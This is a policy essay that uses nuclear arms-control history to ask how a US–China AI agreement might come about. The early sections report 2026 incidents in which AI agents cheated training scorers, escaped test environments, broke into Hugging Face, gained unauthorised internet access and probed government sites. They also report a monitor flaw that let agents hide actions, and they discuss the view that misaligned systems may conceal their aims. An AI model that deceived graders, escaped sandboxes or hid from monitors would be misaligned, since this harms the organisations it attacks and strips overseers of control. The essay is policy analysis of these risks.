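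A Chinese laboratory could repeat the experiment with its own exercises and models, without having to trust an American transcript. In that respect the experiment is more like an ozone measurement than a leaked memo. If the result held in China, Beijing would know that its own training methods could produce the same behaviour.

The experiment also gives a government an excuse to relax. Anthropic put several of its publicly available models through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none behaved as badly. An optimist could conclude that a careful developer can avoid the problem by cleaning up its training exercises, much as Western governments concluded that Chernobyl was a fault of Soviet reactors. Anthropic itself says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, and in a later assessment of the incidents it admitted that its audits before release had given no warning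 of misalignment this severe.

### What the companies changed

The incidents changed company practice within weeks. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold. It now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in this kind of training or in tests. If the monitors raise their most serious alarm, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

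Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It asked outside testers to seal their test environments, check that every task can be solved, and watch the models as they work. It also called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, which no company can provide alone.

The accidents only partly explain the companies' measures. OpenAI also cites early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month in April, well before the July disclosures, and had found problems in more than 10 percent of the exercises.

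OpenAI announced another pause in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to need further pauses as AI developed. The immediate cause was a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. By late that month OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

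These were real sacrifices, but each company made them alone and decided for itself when to end them. A rival government could not have verified either pause, and neither company had promised to stay paused if a competitor moved ahead.

### What Washington considered

Members of Congress mostly responded with measures aimed at American companies. The House "kill switch" bill of 23 July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, two House members, one from each party, proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

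Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, prefers to make developers pay for the damage. He and Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that could make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* also reports that Hawley opposes an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together. Some forms of coordinated slowdown might need such an exemption, so anger about an accident can make a joint pause harder to arrange.

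Hawley had chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. It ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. In the run-up to the November elections, three Democratic senators introduced a separate bill on managing AI risks, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports. The Democrats then won both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what form any action on AI would take.

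The influence of the accidents is also hard to separate from that of the people who warned about them. Another Senate bill, which senior members of both parties were negotiating in September, began largely because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Coxon's warning might have attracted less attention if agents had not broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

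This fits fairly well with the historical pattern, in which an accident that does limited damage first leads to inquiries, reporting and rules at home. President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers, but he soon added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and pointed to its lead over China. In terms of the earlier illustration, the leading country still expected to win and had not raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe enough to want a deal.

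### Will or habit

Those who expect small incidents to build political will can cite Three Mile Island. It led only to voluntary guidelines, but these gave diplomats a starting point after Chernobyl. The AI incidents of 2026 may be having a similar effect. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for failures of its own, and the companies now have monitoring systems and rules for stopping that a later agreement could adopt. Each new victim is also another organisation that wants something done. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world.

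The opposite fear is that people get used to incidents that end without disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers had found that hot gas damaged the seals of its booster rockets on several earlier flights. Because those flights had landed safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

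Something similar happened at OpenAI on a smaller scale. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. A week later, agents overloaded the software store. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms.

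Fixing a problem can also make it seem less alarming. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during these tests. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If both findings are right, they are good news, but they also make a frightening event look like an engineering fault with a known remedy. Governments seldom negotiate treaties about faults that a company says it has fixed. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

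Small incidents seem likely to build political will for small measures. Legislators and engineers get specific problems to fix, while everyone else learns that such problems can be survived. A much larger accident might overcome that complacency, as Chernobyl did for notification rules, but the scenarios depend on it happening while governments can still respond.

Clear evidence of misalignment may also never appear. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a capable system with the wrong aims might notice this and hide it until it no longer needed to. Cotra points out that the July agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she doubts that there will be another warning as clear as this one. If she is right, a year without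 incidents could mean that the repairs had worked or that the agents had become better at hiding, and officials in Washington and Beijing would have no easy way to tell which.

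## Public backlash and mass protest

As a trigger for negotiations, public anger avoids many of the problems that scenario writers have with leaks and accidents, because voters can turn against AI without first establishing what an escaped system was trying to do or whether its maker has fixed the fault. Its weakness is that voters can remove only their own government, while a treaty needs both governments to agree.

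When protest leads to a treaty, it takes three steps. First, protest makes elected leaders fear that racing will lose them their seats, budgets or alliances. Second, they offer talks, which is easy to do and answers the charge that they aren't trying. Third, the talks produce terms that the rival will accept, though the protesters have very little influence over the rival. A leader who only wants to calm the public can stop at the offer and blame the other side for refusing it.

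The American record supports the first two steps better than the third. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) concludes that protest can put arms control, and sometimes a particular proposal, on a government's agenda, but has little influence on the terms once serious negotiations begin. An earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998), found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks, which are the least demanding grade of agreement.

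### When only one side has voters

Christopher Ford, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, thinks protest can do real damage when only one side has to face elections. In *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), he argues that the movement against nuclear weapons put pressure on Western governments and almost none on Moscow. A Soviet official claimed in the early 1980s that "public opinion and official opinion are the same in our society", but Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and the country's best-known dissident, was by then in internal exile.

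Soviet leaders paid attention to protest in the West. A foreign ministry memo recommended proposing a ban on nuclear tests to increase pressure on the United States and Britain through their own antinuclear movements. In 1978 President Carter, facing a campaign that Moscow had encouraged, put off production of the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. Protest had produced American restraint, but the Soviet Union gave up nothing comparable and no treaty resulted.

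China's leaders worry about unrest even though they can't be voted out in a national election. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. The protests were only one reason, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. Mass layoffs caused by AI might worry China's leaders in a similar way.

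That worry could replace the first step by giving Chinese leaders a domestic reason to slow AI down, but it could not easily replace the other two. Beijing could protect jobs without an agreement with Washington, by restricting how companies use AI while its laboratories continued their research. Censors could also stop people from organising around a danger such as loss of control, which few of them have experienced. American officials could not rely on public pressure to hold Beijing to its promises either. Americans could publish evidence that their own government was cheating and vote accordingly, but Chinese citizens could do neither safely.

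### Strontium in the milk

The movement against nuclear testing is probably the best case for protest as a trigger. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). After the Castle Bravo accident of 1954, President Eisenhower complained to his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He saw that a halt to testing would improve America's image, but his Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to continue.

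Voters did not force Eisenhower to halt nuclear testing. His Democratic opponent, Adlai Stevenson, regularly called for a halt while campaigning in October 1956, and Eisenhower beat him easily, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*. Campaigners founded SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, the following year.

The Soviet Union made the decisive move at the end of March 1958, when it announced that it was stopping its tests. This put the United States under great political pressure. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower offered a one-year halt the day after the experts finished. All three powers rushed through some last tests, and formal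 talks opened on 31 October.

Knopf credits protest in America and abroad with making Eisenhower prioritise a test ban over ideas he liked better. Ford replies, using Knopf's own evidence, that Eisenhower waited until scientists told him a ban could be monitored. His advisers also believed that the Soviets needed more tests to correct a fault in their hydrogen bomb, so an immediate halt would favour the United States. The accounts are compatible, because protest seems to have put the test ban on the governments' agenda, and the timing depended on military advice about when it was safe to begin.

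The halt lasted almost three years, but it had no inspectors and either side could end it at any time. In the talks on a permanent ban, American negotiators at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Kennedy, who became president in 1961, was eventually willing to consider five or six, while the Soviets usually offered no more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this obstacle, and protests in New York or London could not have removed it, however large they were.

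The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It had no antinuclear movement at home to restrain it. Kennedy followed two weeks later, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The new tests set off a larger protest. On 1 November 1961, women across the United States went on strike for a day under the slogan "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race". The usual figure is 50,000 women in 60 cities, but *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) notes that it came from the organisers and that the movement's own historian could not confirm it. The women focused on milk because cows ate grass contaminated by fallout, and strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, passed into the milk children drank. Alex Boulton describes how nearly 2,000 women and their children picketed the White House in pouring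 rain in January 1962.

Scientists in St. Louis collected almost 320,000 baby teeth from parents and measured the strontium-90 in them. Ploughshares' *Banding Together for a Nuclear Test Ban* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much as those born in the 1950s, and links the study to the treaty signed in 1963. That finding cannot have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. But earlier results reached Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*.

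Wiesner later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, not the arms controllers inside the government, had persuaded Kennedy to support the treaty. This is strong first-hand testimony. But Kennedy also hoped a ban would stop other countries, above all China, from acquiring the bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

Persuading Kennedy was not enough, because until late spring 1963 Khrushchev rejected a treaty that would have banned all but underground tests. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* explains that he was ready to sign once his scientists showed they could improve weapons by testing underground. The treaty that followed in August needed no inspectors and ended fallout from the superpowers' tests. It did not slow their arms race, and Burr and Montford think it contributed to it by making underground tests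 routine. Women Strike for Peace then turned its attention to Vietnam.

The protesters had won on the part of the problem that people could see. A government that wanted to calm its public about AI could do the equivalent of moving the tests underground by stopping companies from releasing alarming new models while letting them build such models and use them internally for AI research.

### The freeze and the Euromissiles

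In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO agreed both to station 572 new American missiles in Europe and to offer talks on limiting such weapons. A Brookings (2016) history describes the planned deployment partly as a way to gain leverage in those talks. Huge demonstrations against the missiles followed in Western Europe.

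European leaders who feared those crowds pressed President Reagan to negotiate. He agreed, and on 18 November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of that range in Europe and Asia. That evening a State Department official, Richard Burt, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had got the idea from the protesters' banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". Reagan later recalled that the idea "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe".

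Burt was amused because hardly anybody in Washington expected the proposal to succeed. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes officials who say the proposal's designers chose it because Moscow would refuse, which would clear the way for deployment. The American negotiators had no fallback position. Washington took the second step without the third, since it made the offer to satisfy the public and meant the terms to fail.

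The American movement grew slightly later. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told peace groups to stop asking their own government to halt alone and to demand instead that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze by both sides was much harder to dismiss as surrender. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied for it in New York. That autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Senate, where Reagan's party had a majority, defeated a similar one.

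Five polls taken in 1983 found average support of 72 percent for a nuclear freeze, but the freeze never became a treaty. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 states.

The movement did change how the administration behaved. Reagan had wanted to rebuild the American arsenal first, and Knopf finds that the freeze brought him to the negotiating table earlier than he had intended. In April 1982 he began to say in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But pressure for talks did not make either government flexible. In July 1982, about a month after the New York rally, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have left each side with fewer missiles, and both governments rejected it.

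The protest movement that had pushed Washington into talks also made a deal less urgent for Moscow. The governments that had agreed to accept the American missiles all faced elections before the missiles were due to arrive, and The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes the Soviet position as a bet that those elections would break NATO's unity. If the protesters won, Moscow would keep the missiles out without giving up any of its SS-20s.

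The bet failed. Voters in West Germany and Britain elected governments that supported deployment. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn and The Hague in October 1983, but the first missiles arrived in November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in March 1985, and on 8 December 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished this whole class of missiles, which was roughly what the protesters had demanded. The treaty eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016).

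### Protest or leverage

Wittner gives most of the credit for nuclear arms control, including this treaty, to the citizens' campaign. His evidence is strongest on the origin of the zero option, which Reagan and several of his officials said they adopted in response to the protests. The proposal was designed as propaganda, but Reagan had made it publicly and could hardly withdraw it when a Soviet leader accepted.

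Ford argues that the treaty came about despite the protesters, because if NATO had cancelled the missiles as they wanted, Reagan would have had nothing to exchange for the SS-20s. ADST likewise attributes the success largely to NATO's unity. An activist writing in The Nation recalls that many delegates at a German Green Party conference did not know what to make of the treaty, because they had lost the fight over deployment and did not see how much they had shaped the outcome.

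Neither explanation accounts for the timing. By 1987 the American freeze movement had dwindled, and its press coverage had fallen sharply after 1983. The leverage was in place by the end of 1983 but produced no talks for more than a year. Moscow accepted the zero option only after Gorbachev took power. Leverage also doesn't explain why the agreed number was zero, since the missiles could just as well have led to a compromise like Nitze's.

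The most convincing reading is that protest led Washington to make the offer, deployment gave Moscow a reason to want it, and a new Soviet leader accepted it. If so, the treaty depended on a protest movement that was strong enough to make Washington propose something but too weak to stop the missiles from being deployed.

A weakness of Kokotajlo's revised version of Plan A is that American regulation comes first. China might wait, as the Soviet Union did before the elections of 1983, to see what else American voters would concede. This risk would be smaller if the United States could lift the rule when China raced ahead than if the rule were permanent.

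### A ban without the strongest armies

The campaign against landmines shows how quickly public pressure can produce a treaty when governments do not wait for the great powers. Campaigners had been publicising the injuries to farmers and children since the early 1990s, and Knopf notes that they relied mainly on moral argument. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to return in just over a year and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 governments signed in December 1997.

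The United States, Russia and China did not join the mine ban treaty. Washington had asked for exceptions, chiefly for the mines that defended South Korea, and the other governments refused and carried on. Their refusal kept the treaty strict and the negotiations short, but it also left the countries with the largest stocks outside the ban. In 2025 five members that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave because they now thought they might need the mines.

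A landmine ban still spares many people without the great powers, since most victims live in poorer countries, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. Smaller governments could use such a treaty to shame them, but both have ignored the landmine ban for almost thirty years.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans are uneasy about AI and want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent think the government has done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent think it has done too much. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

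Groups that campaign for tighter control of AI report support for stronger measures. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 percent of respondents want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82 percent say companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show it can be controlled. It finds almost no difference between the parties on this, but Democrats are keener on international coordination and Republicans on export controls. That split matters because a treaty would need Senate votes from both parties.

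There is less evidence on public support for a treaty with China than on support for rules at home. The University of Maryland presented survey respondents with arguments for and against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that restraint could help America's enemies. Afterwards, 74 percent favoured a treaty enforced by an international agency. This is encouraging for supporters of a deal, but it concerns one type of weapon, not AI in general.

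An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent. Opponents of a treaty would raise the same threat with voters.

Many Americans are also wrong about who leads the AI race, if Kokotajlo is right that the United States is ahead. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. People who think their country is behind might welcome a truce, as a lagging country would, or they might demand a faster race, and the poll doesn't show which.

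### Power bills, jobs and a distant danger

Much of the organised opposition to AI is directed at data centres. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. That November two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities, in a campaign about rising power bills. Only 14 percent of Annenberg's respondents expect AI to be good for household utility costs, and 19 percent expect it to be good for the economy.

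Protests about superintelligence have been much smaller. In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even the fictional march in *AI 2027* is only about one percent the size of the 1982 New York rally.

Opponents of nuclear testing had a reason to demand an international agreement that opponents of data centres lack. Soviet fallout landed on American pastures, so no American law could keep strontium-90 out of the milk, and anyone who wanted clean milk needed an agreement with Moscow. A state regulator can make a data centre's operator pay for its electricity, and a city can refuse planning permission, both without China's agreement. Either measure might slow the American industry a little, or simply move the data centre to another state.

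Job losses fall somewhere in between. A government can change taxes and benefits without a treaty, but if it restricts AI at work, its companies may lose business to foreign competitors without those limits. Unions and employers might then want the same limits to apply in China. One sceptic about superintelligence, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, promises to support some level of international agreement if AI pushes unemployment above 20 percent. He is only one reader, and 20 percent unemployment would itself be a catastrophe, but his promise shows how anger about jobs could turn into support for a deal.

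One reader of the hospital scenario published by the AI Futures Project expected the public to react late and demand an end to AI, or a pause, without caring whether the systems were aligned. The author conceded that most people would probably focus on the wrong issues. He hoped that the few advocates worried about extinction could form coalitions with larger groups concerned about jobs, copyright and children's safety. In his scenario, the White House takes the strongest measures on the advice of defence and intelligence officials, and the public mainly makes those measures easier to take.

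Such a coalition might sound like Senator Bernie Sanders. He has warned about AI escaping human control, though his main concerns are workers and the power of the very rich. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which the United States could impose without other countries' agreement.

Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* predicts that anti-AI candidates will emerge in both parties by the next presidential election. That would give Plan A the kind of campaign it needs, but not necessarily the result. A candidate can keep a promise to cut power bills or tax AI companies with Congress's help, but a promised treaty also requires Xi Jinping's agreement, and opponents will point this out in debates.

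## Fear of losing and the approach of parity

A president who had promised voters an AI treaty would still need Beijing to prefer a treaty to continuing the race. In Plan A, Beijing prefers the treaty partly because China is losing. Similarly, in the earlier illustration, the side that was behind would have signed an even deal immediately, but the side that was ahead refused because it expected to win.

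A leader that has refused to stop may change its mind if the gap closes until it no longer expects to win, or if it comes to fear that the AI it is racing to build could harm whoever gets it first. Nuclear history offers much more evidence about the first reason than the second. But the side that was behind in the nuclear race often refused to stop too.

A freeze can preserve the leader's advantage. When states race to build missiles, stopping leaves the leader with more of them, so the laggard may do better to keep building until it is equal. An AI pause would leave the United States and China equal in one respect, since neither would have superintelligence, but American companies would still have better models and more chips than their Chinese competitors.

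### An offer from the only nuclear power

The United States had its widest lead in the nuclear race between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic work everywhere. Once that system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, notes that Baruch's main change to an earlier American draft was to add "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

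The order of the steps suited Washington. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. If the arrangement then collapsed, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists might not. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that reversed the order, so that the United States would give up its bombs before the Soviet Union admitted inspectors.

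Stalin had already chosen to close the gap by building a bomb. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center publication that draws on his personal papers, dates his crash programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Stalin's diplomats still kept negotiating. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies.

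According to the Wilson Center, Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped. An outside observer could have mistaken the offer for a lagging power's eagerness to negotiate. In December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nothing came of it because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

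Better terms might have made the Soviet refusal more awkward, but they probably would not have changed it. Stalin strongly feared being behind, as the scenarios require, but he also believed he could catch up, so he built a weapon instead of making a deal.

### From Glassboro to the Moscow summit

By the mid-1960s both countries had missiles that could cross an ocean, and the Soviet Union was building anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. The United States proposed talks in December 1966. It argued that each side would answer the other's defences by building more missiles to get through them, so both would spend a great deal and be no safer.

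President Johnson put this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Read summarised the exchange in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the problem, and that he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defensive ones. Johnson and McNamara assured him that they meant to limit both. Kosygin said that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first, and gave no date.

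Kosygin may simply have disagreed with the Americans about defence. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), Soviet leaders were baffled by the idea that limiting defences could be good, because their generals controlled nuclear strategy and had probably never explained it to them. In a British record of one exchange, published by the National Security Archive, Kosygin calls the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy". But the Soviet Union was also well behind in missiles, and a limit agreed that summer could have kept it in that position.

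The Soviet Union was quickly catching up with the United States. In a 1968 broadcast, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), an American reporter cited McNamara's estimate that the Soviet Union had more than doubled its land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, to over seven hundred. The United States had 1,054 and was not adding any. The reporter argued that Soviet generals would never have accepted talks unless they felt able to negotiate from strength. Raymond Garthoff, executive secretary of the American delegation at the eventual talks, agrees, and writes in *SALT Treaties* that Moscow equivocated until May 1968, when it had numerical parity in sight.

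Johnson announced the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks on 1 July 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August postponed them, and they opened in Helsinki in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two sites with 100 defensive launchers at each. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the levels as follows.

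| Launchers in May 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum on submarines, if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |

The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the United States with 1,710. It did not cover bombers, in which the United States was ahead, and it set no limit on warheads. By then the United States had developed MIRV, which fits several independently aimed warheads on one missile, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

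### Why the Americans signed

Parity may explain why Moscow was willing to talk, but it does not obviously explain why Washington accepted a smaller number of launchers. During the SALT years the Soviet Union was deploying around 200 new land-based missiles a year, while the United States was deploying none. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper from the month of the signing, stated that "we had no ongoing program but MIRV." New submarine missiles were not due until the 1980s. A freeze would therefore stop Soviet construction but block almost nothing the United States had planned to build.

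The United States could in principle have built more missiles, but Congress was unwilling to pay for them. The vote on Safeguard, Nixon's plan for twelve ABM sites, showed how little support he had. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith that would have stopped research on Safeguard and its deployment, according to Time's *MOVING AHEAD, NIXON STYLE*. Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against the amendment, although a tie would have defeated it anyway. A proposal to allow research but forbid deployment failed 49 to 51 the same day, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

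Safeguard's narrow escape gave Nixon something to trade. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) finds that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, used Safeguard as a bargaining chip because they knew it worried the Soviets. Kissinger privately admitted having "no military rationale" for the sites meant to protect American missiles. In April 1970 they offered a limit under which each country could defend only its capital. They may well have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more money. But Soviet negotiators were interested, and Nixon's officials began to worry that Congress would find out.

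By then the two governments had swapped positions since Glassboro. Kosygin had insisted there that any talks cover offensive weapons, in which the Soviet Union was behind. In December 1970, with more land-based missiles than the United States, Moscow proposed limiting defences first and leaving offensive weapons until later. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how Kissinger broke the deadlock through secret talks with the Soviet ambassador. In January 1971 Kissinger offered an ABM agreement if Moscow would also stop starting new land-based missiles, and by late April Moscow had accepted the outline. On Nixon's tapes from those months, Kissinger calls the Soviet deployments "scary" and warns that they pointed towards the ability to strike first.

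Each side thought it might be losing something. The Americans feared the growing number of Soviet missiles, the Soviets feared an American defence built with better technology, and neither had a good answer to the other's programme. These fears are more useful to a scenario writer than the idea that the two arsenals had become equal, because by several measures they hadn't. Nixon's deputy defence secretary, Kenneth Rush, called the American ABM system a "catalyst" for the agreements, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. He had good reason to defend a system on which the government had spent so much, but the course of the talks largely supports his claim.

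### Did parity cause the agreements?

Garthoff's dates are the best evidence that the approach of parity led to the talks, at least on the Soviet side. But satellite surveillance arrived in the same years, and Coe and Vaynman credit it for the success of these talks where the 1964 freeze proposal had failed. The Soviet missile force had also grown from a small fraction of the American force in 1964 to near equality in 1969. Comparing the two cases cannot separate the explanations, since a Soviet Union that was far behind had good reason to reject a freeze however well it could be verified.

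Garthoff writes that the ABM Treaty was also easier to agree because both sides doubted that the available defences were worth their cost. CIA analysts thought in 1970 that Moscow had scaled back its own system because an attacker could overwhelm it. The United States finished its one site in North Dakota and mothballed it in 1975 as too expensive. The two sides gave up little by limiting a weapon that didn't work very well, and there is no reason to expect rivals to be as willing to limit a technology that earns its owners more every year.

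Later events suggest that parity was not a sufficient cause. The rough balance lasted for the rest of the Cold War, yet the next treaty on strategic weapons took seven years to negotiate and the United States never ratified it. Parity seems to have been closer to a precondition. It removed the Soviet reason for refusing a freeze, and American worry about where the numbers were heading supplied much of the remaining motive.

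The rivals also left out MIRV, in which the United States was clearly ahead. Kissinger opposed a ban, partly because he thought it would weaken American retaliation, and the Soviets' counterproposals effectively rejected the American terms for limiting MIRV. Moscow caught up during the 1970s, and both countries put many more warheads on the launchers they had agreed to freeze. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about MIRV. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way if it capped the number of chips but left each side free to pursue better algorithms, where the United States leads.

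### Star Wars at Reykjavik

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is the usual example of a lagging power frightened into concessions. President Reagan announced it in March 1983 as a programme to develop defences, some of them space-based, against ballistic missiles, and critics nicknamed it Star Wars. In the popular version, the Soviet Union could not match the technology, realised it had lost, and made peace.

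Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to stop SDI. When he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered to halve strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the two men discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. But he tied this to a ten-year commitment to the ABM Treaty during which, according to the American record published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, "there should be only laboratory research" on defences. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

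*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) recounts that Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev dismissed the offer as ridiculous because the Americans would not even share milking machines. A Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, told the American negotiators that their position required "an exceptional level of trust". Under Plan A, a laggard would also have to believe that the United States will share its most valuable technology. The plan's inspections and transparency rules may make that promise easier to check than Reagan's, but Washington would still have to keep it after a change of president.

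The Soviet side was less desperate than popular accounts suggest. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that missile defences probably wouldn't work, and that extra warheads and decoys could defeat them cheaply if they did. He seems to have been more alarmed by the Pershing II missiles the Americans had already deployed in West Germany, which he called "a gun pressed to our temple", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*.

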